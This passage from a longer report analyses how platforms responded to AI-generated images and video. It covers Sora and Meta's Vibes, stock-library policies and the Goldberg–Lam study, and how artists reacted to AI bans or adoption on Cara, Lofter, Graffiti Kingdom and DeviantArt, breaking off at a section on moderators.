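In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of only AI-generated video, inside its Meta AI app. A few days later, OpenAI launched its own AI-only video feed as a separate app called Sora. Neither company presented its feed as a way to keep AI-generated content out of other places. OpenAI wanted to start a new social network around sharing AI creations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and Sora let people make realistic digital doubles of themselves to appear in videos.

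Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* distinguishes Meta's Vibes from OpenAI's Sora by their intended users. It applies an old rule of thumb that 90 per cent of people online only consume, 9 per cent edit or share content, and 1 per cent create it. On this view, Meta built Vibes for the 90 per cent and OpenAI built Sora for the 9 per cent.

Sora went to the top of Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* quotes estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that monthly downloads rose from 2.5 million in October 2025 to 3.2 million in November, then fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI discontinues Sora* (2026) reports roughly 1.1 million in February.

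OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing the app. The closure also ended a deal with Disney, which would have licensed more than 200 characters for AI video and invested $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands.

In *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, Barmack takes Sora's history as a sign that few people wanted to watch such videos. The download figures fit that reading but don't prove it, because they count new installations, which often fall after a well-publicized launch, and not how long people kept watching. Sora also quickly filled with deepfakes of celebrities and politicians, which caused trouble for OpenAI regardless of audience size. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) adds that the closure fitted a wider change in the company's strategy.

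In February 2026, Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app. It had just reported that people generated three times as much content in the Meta AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as they had a year earlier. Social Media Today calls this comparison a little misleading because Vibes did not exist the year before. The figure also counts only what people made, so it doesn't show whether Vibes attracted many viewers. There is little public information about how Vibes has done since then.

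Separate feeds such as Vibes and Sora could in principle reduce the number of AI videos in ordinary feeds, by giving people who enjoy these videos a place to watch them and people who make them a sympathetic audience. But neither came with a rule that kept AI-generated videos off Instagram or TikTok, and creators had good reason to post on those platforms too, because most viewers were there.

Separate AI feeds appear to have supplied videos to ordinary feeds. Vibes let people post their clips directly to Stories and Reels on Instagram and Facebook, according to ContentGrip's *Meta spins off Vibes as a standalone app for AI-generated videos*. Business Ghana's *TikTok will let you choose how much AI generated content* reports that realistic AI-generated videos had been appearing on TikTok since Sora's launch. TikTok's slider was meant to recognise output from tools including Sora.

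This shows that videos moved from one kind of feed to the other, but not that ordinary feeds ended up with more AI-generated content than they would have had otherwise. The same people might have made and posted similar clips using another generator. A researcher could test this by checking whether, after Sora closed, accounts that had posted many Sora videos to TikTok reduced their total output of AI-generated videos more than accounts that had always used other tools. If they just switched generators, the Sora app had added little to TikTok's supply of such videos.

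## Stock image libraries that sell, label or refuse AI images

A stock image library licenses ready-made pictures, mostly to businesses and publishers. A magazine that needs a picture of a woman at a market stall can license one in minutes instead of hiring a photographer. Buyers pay both for the picture and for the assurance that they have the right to use it. A library that sells AI-generated pictures therefore has to vouch for pictures whose legal status is still in dispute.

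Getty Images, Shutterstock and Adobe all let customers generate pictures with AI, but they differ on whether photographers and illustrators may upload AI-generated pictures for sale.

### The rules at Getty, Shutterstock and Adobe

Getty Images refuses files that contributors have created or modified with any generative model, though it accepts limited retouching, including with AI tools. When the ban began in 2022, Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, told Hyperallergic that the number of pictures affected in the company's creative library was "extremely limited", as far as the company knew.

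Getty's own generator was trained only on licensed pictures, and the company offers legal protection of up to $50,000 for each picture the generator produces, according to Getty Images' *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery*. This is consistent with Getty's copyright objection, because Getty knows what its own model was trained on but can't know that about a contributor's model. Its marketing is harder to defend. Getty's sister site iStock promises that people made every picture in its library, then encourages customers to alter those pictures with AI, as Juniper (2026) points out in *“Always AI-free” says iStock*. The promise covers only what the customer downloads, so someone who sees the finished advertisement learns very little from it.

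Getty also signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in June 2026, according to *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026). Seven months earlier, the High Court in London had rejected most of Getty's claims against Stability AI, which Getty accused of training an image generator on its pictures without permission.

Shutterstock's *Content Policy Updates* gives two reasons for refusing AI-generated pictures from contributors. Contributors must prove that they own what they submit, and Shutterstock argues that no individual can own a picture made by a model that drew on many artists' work. Shutterstock also wants to pay the artists whose work trained the model, which it can't do if it doesn't know which model made the picture.

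Shutterstock's second reason for refusing AI images is stronger than its first. If nobody can own AI output because the model learned from many artists, then nobody can own the output of Shutterstock's generator either. But Shutterstock does know whose pictures trained its generator, and by September 2023 it had paid photographers more than $4 million from a contributor fund, according to PetaPixel.

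Adobe Stock accepts AI-generated pictures only if they are labelled, and it makes contributors responsible for much of the legal risk. Contributors may not name an artist, real person or fictional character in a prompt, title or keyword, or imply that a picture shows an actual news event. A picture based on an identifiable person needs a model release, a form in which that person agrees to the use of their likeness. Adobe can remove pictures or close accounts that break these rules, but it has no obvious way to see what someone typed into another company's generator.

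None of these policies protects a library from customers who generate their own pictures. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined this risk when it reviewed a planned merger of Getty and Shutterstock. Early in the review, it thought doubts about authenticity, quality and licensing would keep most buyers from replacing stock pictures with generated ones, Capital Brief reported. By May 2026, however, the CMA expected large AI companies to compete increasingly with both libraries, so its *Anticipated Acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026) found no substantial loss of competition in stock pictures.

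Adobe's president, David Wadhwani, told investors that the company's traditional stock business "saw a steeper decline than we expected", according to a forum post by Pieter12. Schonauer (2026), in *State of the Art*, reports an analysis that attributes the decline to Adobe's Firefly.

### How much of a library is AI-generated

The best public figures for the AI share of a stock library come from Robert Kneschke, a photo producer who tracks Adobe Stock. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that he counted 8.5 million AI-generated images in May 2023, or 2.5 per cent of the collection. By April 2025 there were 313 million AI-generated images and 342 million others, so the AI share was about 48 per cent. Adobe disputes the percentage, but the statement PetaPixel quotes does not include a different figure.

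This count is more than a year and a half old. According to Digital Camera World's *How Adobe Stock AI Studio is helping brands build better image libraries* (2026), Adobe Stock had nearly a billion items by August 2026, including videos, music and templates, so the share may have changed. The count also measures what is on offer, and buyers may choose AI-generated pictures more or less often than their share of the library suggests.

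The volume of AI images also hurt contributors who didn't use AI. Kneschke reports that Adobe accepted more than 29 million AI-generated pictures a month in early 2025. The wait for a new picture to appear grew from a few days to sometimes two months or more, and Adobe rejected many more submissions as too similar to existing ones. In May 2025 it limited uploads based on factors including each contributor's past sales and acceptance rate.

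### Why more pictures can mean fewer sales

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) is the most detailed study of what happens when a library admits AI-generated pictures. It begins with a simple model of the market.

Each potential seller can make one picture without AI, make one with AI, or stay out of the market. Sellers with low costs without AI have high costs with it, and vice versa. Prices are fixed. Buyers decide whether searching the library is worth the effort. Those who search see one picture at random and buy it if they like it enough.

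Let *N* be the share of potential sellers who offer a picture made without AI, and *G* the share who offer one made with AI. Let *r*<sub>N</sub> and *r*<sub>G</sub> be the chances that someone who sees each kind of picture buys it. The share of buyers who search is then

*S* = (*N* *r*<sub>N</sub> + *G* *r*<sub>G</sub>) / (*N* + *G*) + β(*N* + *G*)

The first part is the average chance of finding something worth buying. The second is the attraction of a bigger library, with β measuring how much buyers value choice. If there are *I* buyers and *J* potential sellers, a picture made without AI can expect this many sales:

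*I* *S* *r*<sub>N</sub> / (*J*(*N* + *G*))

Adding pictures therefore draws in more buyers, which raises *S*, but it also divides those buyers among more pictures. Goldberg and Lam call this division congestion.

Suppose 1,000 people search a library of 500 pictures and 40 per cent of them buy one, making 400 sales, or 0.8 per picture. AI-generated pictures then double the library to 1,000. If the new pictures are good, perhaps 1,400 people search and 45 per cent buy. Sales rise to 630 but fall to 0.63 per picture. If the new pictures are bad, perhaps 900 people search and 25 per cent buy. Sales fall to 225 because the poor pictures drive buyers away, including from sellers of good pictures.

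The model allows either outcome, depending on how much cheaper AI is and how buyers rate what it makes.

### Where the library allowed AI and where it didn't

Goldberg and Lam studied a large library that they don't name. In December 2022, it announced that contributors could sell AI-generated pictures if they labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The library still banned AI in editorial pictures, which show real brands or are meant for news.

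The researchers treated 1,841 search terms as separate markets. In 395 of them, such as "Starbucks", the pictures were mainly editorial, so AI couldn't enter. The others, such as "tennis ball", were mostly open to it. The data covered about 3.3 million pictures from 62,000 contributors. For each outcome *Y* in market *m* and month *t*, they estimated

*Y*<sub>mt</sub> = β<sub>1</sub>(months 1–6 × open to AI) + β<sub>2</sub>(month 7 onwards × open to AI) + market effect + month effect + error

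This is a difference-in-differences model. The market effects remove permanent differences between search terms, and the month effects remove changes that affected the whole library. β<sub>2</sub> is the effect once the policy was in force.

The brand markets are an unusual comparison group because 82 per cent of their new pictures sold before AI, compared with 24 per cent in the other markets. Similar trends matter more than similar sales rates, and data from earlier months mostly confirm that the two groups had moved roughly in parallel. Sellers could also have responded to AI by moving into brand pictures, which would exaggerate the difference. When the researchers compared each open market mainly with the brand markets least like it, the estimated fall in new pictures made without AI shrank from 20 to 13 per cent.

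A different problem is that image generators outside the library improved at the same time. A company can use one to make a generic office scene, but a newspaper that needs a picture of a real Starbucks can't. Some of the lost sales in the open markets may therefore have gone to these generators rather than to the library's AI sellers. Goldberg and Lam thought this unlikely because buyers come to the library for reliable sourcing and rights. The CMA's change of mind and Adobe's falling stock business make it more plausible now, though the study's data end in 2024.

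### What happened to sellers, pictures and sales

The regressions use logarithms, so a coefficient *b* means the outcome was multiplied by *e<sup>b</sup>*. The coefficient for new pictures was 0.786, which is an increase of 119 per cent (*e*<sup>0.786</sup> = 2.19). The paper's introduction gives the increase as 78 per cent, apparently a misreading of the coefficient as a percentage, and its figure for total sales seems to have the same error. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, repeats both figures. The table also includes revised estimates from a talk abstract, Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

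| Monthly outcome | 2025 introduction | 2025 coefficients, converted | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| Sellers not using AI | −23% | −22% | −29% |
| New pictures | +78% | +119% | +136% |
| New pictures made without AI | about 800 fewer | −20% | −15% |
| Total sales | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of pictures made without AI | no figure | −32% | −28% |

The results all point in the same direction, but their sizes are uncertain. The figure of 800 is especially hard to interpret because, by the paper's averages, the open markets had been receiving about 54,000 new pictures a month, and a fifth of that would be about 10,800.

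The growth in total sales is the least certain of these results. The researchers could see whether a picture had ever sold but not when, so they assumed that any sale came in its first month. When they spread sales over later months, the growth in total sales fell from 48 to 13 per cent, while the loss for pictures made without AI barely changed, at 34 per cent. The evidence that AI took sales from other pictures is therefore stronger than the evidence that it greatly enlarged the market.

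The chance that a new picture would sell also fell, by about 5 percentage points overall and by nearly 6 for pictures made without AI. This matches the first case in the invented example, where total sales rise but sales per picture fall.

The number of active sellers not using AI was down 16 per cent in the six months after the announcement, before many AI-generated pictures had arrived, so competition can't explain much of the drop. Goldberg and Lam suggest that some people disliked the policy. They found forum posts asking how anyone could compete with AI, but none from people announcing that they were leaving.

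The evidence for greater variety is much weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction reports an increase of 28 to 35 per cent, depending on the measure of similarity between pictures. Dividing the coefficients in the paper's tables by the averages gives 2.8 to 3.5 per cent, so the introduction may contain a misplaced decimal point. These figures also measure how far new pictures moved from a market's old average, which isn't quite the same as variety. A direct measure of the spread among new pictures rose by about 6 per cent. Goldberg's 2026 abstract is more cautious, reporting that AI-generated pictures cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which could limit their value.

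Quality is also difficult to measure. Goldberg and Lam trained a model to predict from a picture and its tags whether it would sell, using pictures uploaded before AI images were allowed. By this measure, new pictures improved by about 1 per cent according to the table, 2 per cent according to the introduction and 10 per cent according to the 2026 abstract. A picture scores well if it resembles those that used to sell, and generators are good at imitating them.

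### Pictures of people and niche subjects

Goldberg and Lam expected AI to affect pictures of people differently from other pictures. Hiring models is expensive, which gives AI an advantage, but a generated face can resemble a real person, which raises the question of whether a model release is needed. They also compared markets that had more than 374 pictures before the policy with markets that had fewer. The percentages below are converted from their coefficients.

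| Markets | New pictures | New pictures made without AI | Total sales | Sales of pictures made without AI | Chance of sale for a picture made without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly people | +145% | −17% | +59% | −32% | −6.8 points |
| Other subjects | +87% | −23% | +33% | −31% | −4.0 points |
| Small | +163% | −13% | +63% | −23% | −7.2 points |
| Large | +85% | −25% | +35% | −38% | −4.2 points |

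AI increased image production most in small markets, probably because few people had found their subjects worth photographing. Total sales also rose most in these markets, so buyers wanted at least some of the new images.

The number of new pictures made without AI fell only about half as much in small markets as in large ones, and sales of those pictures also fell less. The paper's abstract describes small niche markets as "particularly at risk", which is true of the balance between AI-generated and other pictures, because the AI-generated ones arrived so fast.

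### Who gained and who lost

Sellers who used AI gained as a group, since they account for all the growth in sales. Buyers probably gained too, because they bought more pictures than before.

The library's gain is less certain than Goldberg and Lam suggest, because its customers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures. In the paper's example, a $30 plan covers ten pictures and the contributor receives $1 for each one used. If a customer who had been downloading five a month now downloads all ten, the library still earns $30 but pays out $10 instead of $5. More downloads help the library only if they come from new subscribers, larger plans or customers who would otherwise have cancelled.

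Sellers who didn't use AI lost sales overall, but the estimated loss per remaining seller depends on the version of the study. In the 2025 estimates, their total sales fell by 32 per cent and their number by 22 per cent, so sales per remaining seller fell by roughly 12 per cent. In the 2026 revision, both fell by nearly the same percentage, so sales per remaining seller would be about unchanged and the main losers would be those who left. Kim and colleagues' study of pixiv likewise found that illustrators posted less after AI arrived.

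Goldberg told Waikar that the sellers who left were probably producing lower-quality work, and said about their being squeezed out, "Is that a bad thing? I'm not sure." But Goldberg and Lam infer that some of these sellers had held a substantial share of their markets, because the markets for pictures made without AI became more concentrated. A standard index of concentration, which adds up the squares of sellers' market shares and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly, rose by 539 points from an average of about 1,400.

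The researchers conclude that their findings don't support banning AI from creative markets. But they did not attempt a full welfare analysis, and the findings alone can't determine how to weigh buyers' wider choice against photographers' lost income.

### Whether the labels helped

AI-generated pictures in the study were supposed to be labeled from the start in every market that admitted them. The study therefore measures the effect of admitting labeled AI pictures, and can't show what would have happened if the library had admitted AI pictures without labels.

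Goldberg and Lam still suggest that labels help AI-generated and other pictures coexist. They note that more sellers kept working without AI in the markets for pictures of people, and think that labels and legal releases let those sellers distinguish their work. This is plausible for an advertiser who wants to show real customers. But the same labelling rule applied to pictures of tennis balls, so the rule alone can't explain the difference. Legal releases might explain it, as might the difficulty of generating convincing people.

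The sales figures also give the idea little support. Non-AI images lost about as many sales in the markets for pictures of people as elsewhere, and their chance of selling fell more. Photographers of people kept uploading more than others did, but didn't gain sales from it. Sellers may also be surviving by changing their subjects, since Goldberg reports that non-AI production has moved into niches.

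Labels could help because the library's search filter uses them to separate AI-generated pictures from others. In the earlier example, a buyer who filtered out AI would search 500 pictures instead of 1,000, so each human-made picture would compete with fewer others. The filter matters more because the library charges the same price for both kinds. Horton and colleagues found that people think AI-labelled pictures look less expensive, but a buyer who values them less can't pay less for them here and can only avoid them.

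Like pixiv's filter, this one depends on sellers labelling their images honestly. The library screens uploads with software and human reviewers, and suspends sellers who lie, but some unlabelled AI images may still get through. In *KI Bilder ohne Kennzeichnung* (2025), a contributor to Adobe's forum complained of seeing countless AI-generated pictures with the filter on. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but if the library in the study had it too, some AI-generated pictures would have been counted as human work, and human production would have fallen by more than estimated.

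A library could test the effect of labels directly by giving a random half of new subscribers a filter that hides AI-generated pictures by default, which they could switch off. For the other half, the filter would be off by default. If the first group licensed many more human-made pictures and renewed as often as the second, labels would be protecting human sellers with little inconvenience to buyers. If most of the first group switched the filter off or cancelled, that would suggest that buyers care more about finding a suitable picture than about who made it.

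## How artists respond when an art site bans or adopts AI

The stock library in Goldberg and Lam's study began losing sellers soon after it announced that it would accept AI-generated pictures, before many of those pictures had arrived. Art sites are more vulnerable to such a reaction because most of their artists upload for free and can easily post somewhere else.

### Bans, protests and reversals

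Newgrounds, Fur Affinity and InkBlot banned AI-generated pictures in 2022, within months of image generators reaching the public, but ArtStation refused to. That December, artists covered the site with copies of a "no AI" sign, but ArtStation kept the AI-generated pictures and said it didn't want to stifle AI research, according to Creative Bloq's *The rise of Cara*. Almost four years later, *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (Foley, 2026) reported that the site was acting, though some artists thought there was an easier solution.

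DeviantArt adopted AI on 11 November 2022, when it launched DreamUp, a generator that could make three pictures in a minute for less than ten cents a prompt. Lin (2024) recounts in *Hiding From Generative AI* that DeviantArt made all the art on the site available for AI training unless the artist opted out. The company reversed that default two days later, but many artists closed their accounts or stopped posting. In January 2023, artists sued DeviantArt and two AI companies, Stability AI and Midjourney. DeviantArt began requiring labels on AI-generated work in June 2023.

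Other companies backed down faster. The makers of Clip Studio Paint, a drawing program, announced an image generator but withdrew it days later after artists complained. In May 2023, the Japanese sites Fanbox, Fantia and Ci-en, where fans pay artists a monthly subscription, stopped accepting AI-generated work. Fanbox belongs to pixiv, which still allows AI-generated pictures on its main site.

### Sites that admit only human work

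Sites that describe themselves as places for human art set different limits on AI. The rules below come from *Platform AI Policies*, the online appendix to a study of two Chinese art sites.

| Site | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fur Affinity | No work made with AI, and no work derived from AI-generated content |
| Newgrounds (art section) | No AI-generated art, but a declared AI background behind a human-made character is allowed |
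| Cara | No AI-generated work in portfolios, but labelled examples are allowed in news and discussion |
| INPRNT | No prints of work generated completely by AI |
| Dribbble | Nothing wholly AI-generated, and artists should preferably mention AI assistance |
| Cubebrush | AI-generated work is allowed with a label, but the site then hides it from search and storefronts |

An illustrator who paints a character over an AI-generated background could post the result on Newgrounds but not on Fur Affinity. Cubebrush formally allows AI-generated work, but in practice its rule is close to a ban for sellers. In music, Bandcamp's "substantial part" rule falls between those of Fur Affinity and INPRNT.

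Cara is the clearest test of whether artists want a site that bans AI-generated pictures. The photographer Jingna Zhang planned it after ArtStation declined to ban them, and founded it at the start of 2023. In June 2024 it grew from 40,000 users to 700,000 in a week, according to PetaPixel's *Cara App, an Anti-AI and Instagram Alternative, Explodes in Popularity* (2024).

Some artists may have joined Cara to escape AI-generated pictures, and others to keep their own work out of training data. My Modern Met's *Cara, the Anti-AI Social Media Platform for Artists* explains that Meta was preparing to train AI on public Instagram posts and that American users had no way to opt out. The growth figure counts everyone who signed up, and some of them may never have posted.

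Cara can do much more to keep AI-generated images off its site than to stop automated programs from collecting its users' pictures for AI training. It runs a detector that blocks AI-generated uploads. It also attaches a "NoAI" tag to every picture, which asks these programs not to collect it for training but can't enforce this. *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that Cara "was targeted by AI scrapers three times in August 2026" despite its tags.

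The first scraper, an AI enthusiast, took about 12 million images for a "fun project", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026). The second collected about 9 million image addresses, and the third took 123,000 images along with names, locations and written posts. These figures come from Cara's own timeline, as reported in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找* (林, 2026). The first scraper apologised, deleted the data and is now helping Zhang build Lantern, a tool meant to alert artists when their work appears in a public dataset. Cara failed to get the second dataset removed from Hugging Face, which said it contained only links to public pictures.

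A ban on AI-generated pictures may make a site more attractive to scrapers, because training on AI output can damage a model. Artists who move to a human-only site therefore see fewer AI pictures but get little protection from having their work used for training.

### Two Chinese sites that chose opposite sides

Cara's growth shows that many artists were interested in an alternative, but not what happens when an existing site changes its policy. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Huang, Fu and Ghose, 2026) examines two Chinese sites that made opposite decisions about AI within two weeks of each other.

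Graffiti Kingdom, a site for original illustration, banned AI-generated art on 22 February 2023. It said it would review earlier uploads and punish violations. Lofter, a larger site for art, photography and fan work, opened a generator for profile pictures on 6 March. Artists were furious, even though Lofter said the same day that it hadn't trained the tool on users' work. Lofter restricted the tool on 7 March, took it offline by 8 March and apologised twice over the following week.

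Each decision affected everyone on the site at once, leaving no unaffected artists there for comparison. Huang and colleagues therefore compared artists at the same point in their membership instead of on the same date. For example, they took artists who had joined Lofter 12 months before the generator's launch and looked at the three months after the launch. The comparison group had joined 15 to 19 months before the launch, so they had completed the same months of membership before the generator existed. The researchers then applied difference-in-differences to the two groups.

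This assumes that successive groups of newcomers behave alike. The researchers dropped 4 of 48 groups on Lofter and 5 of 36 on Graffiti Kingdom because the earlier artists' activity seemed to predict that of the later ones. In the remaining groups, uploads did not differ significantly in the months before each decision.

The table shows the estimated changes after each decision. The first row for each site is converted from the coefficients of a Poisson regression, a model suited to counts with many zeros.

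| Site and outcome | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lofter: works uploaded | −23% | −45% | −44% |
| Lofter: share of artists who uploaded anything | −2.8 points | −6.5 points | −6.6 points |
| Graffiti Kingdom: works uploaded | +19% | +13% | −7% |
| Graffiti Kingdom: share of artists who uploaded anything | +1.6 points | +1.4 points | +0.9 points |

The fall on Lofter is large by every measure the researchers used, but the rise on Graffiti Kingdom is much less certain. Only the first of Graffiti Kingdom's three changes in works uploaded is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although all the changes in its share of active artists are significant.

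The Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), a summary of a talk by Fu, gives a much smaller drop for Lofter of "more than 15%". This figure probably comes from the researchers' main model, which uses the logarithm of works plus one. The model adds one because zero has no logarithm, but this distorts percentages when most artists upload nothing in a typical month. On this scale, going from no works to one counts as a change of 0.69, while going from ten to eleven counts as 0.09. The Poisson estimates are easier to interpret.

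According to the same summary, the rise on Graffiti Kingdom faded after about two months, but in the published appendix it lasts for all six months studied. This result is fragile, since the third-month estimate on the logarithmic scale is 0.006 with one set of comparison groups and 0.020 with another. On Lofter, the estimated drop was still about two thirds of its peak after six months.

There is weaker evidence from pixiv that restrictions can attract artists. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) found that the number of new creators recovered after pixiv tightened its AI rules in May 2023, but this is only a before-and-after comparison.

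### The tool or the message

Huang and colleagues argue that artists were responding to what each decision signalled about AI's role on the site, the site's commitment to human artists, and how much competition to expect. In NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026), they say people learn from such choices "how much their own skills and contributions will be valued".

Lofter removed its image generator after two days, but uploads stayed down for at least six months. This is the study's best evidence that competition from the generator's pictures didn't cause the lasting drop, since nobody could use the tool after its removal. Even before removing it, Lofter had stopped people from downloading or publishing the pictures it made.

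The researchers also used a language model to pick out artists' posts that expressed an opinion about AI art, then identify the reasons for disliking it. The three main concerns were that AI would replace artists, that its pictures were poor, and that it infringed copyright. Eleven students from Chinese art academies checked about 100 posts for each step. The model's answers matched the students' majority view on whether a post expressed an opinion in 94 per cent of cases, on whether the opinion was favourable in 92 per cent, and on the main reason for disliking AI in 81 per cent.

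Only 7 per cent of the complaints focused on the tool, according to the Marketing Science Institute. The researchers sorted negative posts from around the time of the launch into those about the tool, those about Lofter's decision to deploy it, and those about AI in general. The 7 per cent figure is less decisive than it sounds, because this sorting doesn't show what prompted each post. If an artist wrote "AI is theft" on the day of the launch, the post would count as being about AI in general, whether the tool had provoked it or the artist had never heard of the tool. The other 93 per cent combines these general complaints with those about Lofter's decision, which are the only ones directly about the site.

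Lofter's apologies don't fit the signalling account well. By 16 March the site had announced a rule against passing off AI-generated content as original, a system to block scraping, and plans for a separate AI section. If artists respond to a site's stance, these promises should have brought some of them back quickly, but the recovery was slow. Perhaps artists didn't believe the promises, which would have been reasonable, since the researchers found no public evidence that the separate section ever opened. The slow recovery would also make sense if artists had got used to posting elsewhere.

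Other events in March 2023, when AI was constantly in the news, could have affected uploads. The researchers found no AI-related decisions at five competing Chinese sites around that time. Uploads also fell on Lofter and rose on Graffiti Kingdom when the researchers compared the same artists' uploads with those from a year earlier, which removes seasonal patterns. These opposite changes are the most convincing evidence that the sites' own decisions mattered, because general alarm about AI should have reduced uploads on both.

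They also checked whether earlier trends in uploads, likes and reviews predicted when each site would act, and found no such relationship. This adds very little, because a test with 31 months of data and a single decision per site could hardly have detected one.

The changes at the two sites may not be independent. An artist with accounts on both could have stopped posting on Lofter and posted more on Graffiti Kingdom, so part of the rise there may have come from Lofter's mistake rather than the ban. Huang and colleagues found that artists who used several sites cut their Lofter uploads more than others did, as did popular artists and those averse to AI. Artists with accounts elsewhere may have moved their work, or they may have had less to lose by stopping.

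The results suggest that an art site can lose far more uploads by adopting AI than it would gain by banning it. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one decision of each kind, on sites with different audiences. Graffiti Kingdom's artists may also have expected a ban and so learned little from the announcement.

### DeviantArt and the same artists on Instagram

Lin's study of DreamUp compares artists on the same site over the same dates who differed in their exposure to AI. The exposed group is 4,388 digital artists, who work in programs like Photoshop and make pictures that an image generator can imitate. The comparison group is 559 craft artists, who post photographs of jewellery, dolls, woodwork and other physical objects that a generator can't make.

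All of these artists had appeared in DeviantArt's daily selection of featured work before 2021, and none had tagged any work as AI-generated. Some could have used AI secretly, but out of about eight thousand artists, Lin found only four who hadn't disclosed AI use but whose work carried DeviantArt's own AI label.

After DreamUp launched, digital artists posted 21 per cent fewer works a month than they would have if they had followed the craft artists' trend. Digital artists had averaged 1.43 works a month, so each posted about one fewer work every three months. Other versions of the model give falls of 10 to 19 per cent, and an ordinary linear regression on the full data gives 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. Part of the gap arises because craft artists posted slightly more after the launch. On the other hand, Lin collected the data about ten months after the launch, so the study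 missed some of the angriest artists, who had already deleted their accounts.

Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 all became widely available in 2022, in the four months before DreamUp. If these tools had discouraged digital artists from drawing, their uploads to DeviantArt would have fallen even without DreamUp.

Lin found professional or business Instagram accounts for 1,467 of the artists and compared their posts there, where DreamUp changed nothing directly. If these artists had been drawing less, their posts should have fallen on both sites.

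| Where the same artists posted | Estimated change for digital artists, relative to craft artists | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| DeviantArt | −24% | −42% to 0% |
| Instagram | −6% | −18% to +8% |

Lin concludes that the artists were withholding work from DeviantArt rather than producing less. This is the most natural reading, but the two ranges (calculated here from Lin's coefficients and standard errors) overlap considerably, and a fall of 15 per cent on both sites would also fit the data. Both estimates are imprecise because only 170 of the 1,467 were craft artists. Directly comparing each artist's change on DeviantArt with their change on Instagram would be more informative than estimating the two separately.

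Lin also used Instagram to check whether artists were keeping their best pictures off DeviantArt. Pictures they posted to both sites had always received more Instagram likes than those they posted only to Instagram, and this gap didn't change significantly after DreamUp launched. More successful artists on DeviantArt didn't cut back more than less successful ones, whereas on Lofter popular artists cut back most.

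### Why artists held work back

Lin attributes the withholding to concern about copyright, because DeviantArt announced when it launched DreamUp that art on the site would be available for training. A study by Peukert and colleagues, which Lin cites, supports the idea that training alone can discourage people from uploading. After a stock photo site released 25,000 pictures for AI research, the photographers who had taken them cut their new uploads by 40 per cent.

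Competition from AI may also lead artists to post less. Kim and colleagues found that pixiv illustrators posted 10.1 per cent less than comic artists after another company launched NovelAI, an image generator that was particularly good at anime, so uploads can fall even if a site doesn't embrace AI itself. Viewers also added 28 to 32 per cent fewer new bookmarks per illustration, relative to comics.

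Lin found no clear fall in views or downloads per picture for digital artists on DeviantArt. In slides with the same title, Lin (2025) therefore suggests that fear of future competition, or anger, is the more likely explanation. This is consistent with the pixiv result, because illustrators on pixiv may have been reacting to a loss of audience that had already happened, and those on DeviantArt to one they expected.

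In the pixiv study, the most productive 1 per cent of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15 per cent, while the least productive half posted about 7 per cent more. Lin studied only artists whom DeviantArt had featured, so the average member may have reacted less than Lin's estimate implies.

### Whether the work was lost or moved

Artists with Instagram accounts kept posting there at roughly the same rate, so they seem to have stopped copying some of their work to DeviantArt. Fans could probably still see those pictures on Instagram.

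These artists are only 30 per cent of Lin's sample, though, and people with business accounts have an unusually strong reason to keep posting. The rest may have moved to sites that Lin didn't track, shown their work only to paying supporters, or drawn less. The Lofter study doesn't resolve this uncertainty either. Instagram also wasn't a permanent refuge, as the rush to Cara in 2024 showed.

Judged by total uploads alone, DeviantArt would have seemed to be thriving after DreamUp, even as artists who didn't use AI were withdrawing. About 11 per cent of the artists in Lin's full sample used AI, and those of them already on the site posted 55 to 60 per cent more after DreamUp. New arrivals who used AI were far more prolific, and those who joined in August 2023 averaged around 1,500 works a month in their first three months.

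*At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) describes a similar split in a sample of 250 artists with more than 2,000 followers each on ArtStation and DeviantArt. Established artists uploaded less and newer ones more. But the researchers also blame the earlier boom in NFTs (tradable certificates of ownership for digital art) and didn't try to separate the two causes.

### What uploads reveal about attitudes

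Upload counts are a poor measure of what artists think about AI. An artist who posts less may be protesting, keeping work out of AI training data, earning less from each post or working on a longer project. An artist who hates AI may keep posting because clients look for illustrators on the site. Lin found that digital artists were about as likely as craft artists to remain active on DeviantArt after DreamUp launched, and suggests that many still wanted to show what they could do.

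Artists can also respond in ways that upload counts don't measure. The questionnaire in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) asks artists whether they have removed old work, posted lower-resolution versions, used Glaze (a tool that alters pictures to hinder AI imitation) or started learning AI tools. An artist who did the first three could strongly oppose AI and still upload as often as before.

AI-averse artists cut their Lofter uploads more, which is the most direct link between opinion and behaviour in these studies. But this finding leaves out artists who never wrote about AI, and they may have left quietly or not cared. A site could learn more by surveying a random sample of its artists before announcing a policy, then tracking their uploads afterwards. If artists with no strong opinion about AI also posted less, opposition to AI couldn't fully explain the decline.

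## What moderators do and what enforcement records show

Unpaid volunteers often enforce a site's rules about AI. Reddit, a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits, leaves most decisions about AI to the volunteers who moderate each one, so thousands of groups have had to decide for themselves what to allow.

### Rules that communities write

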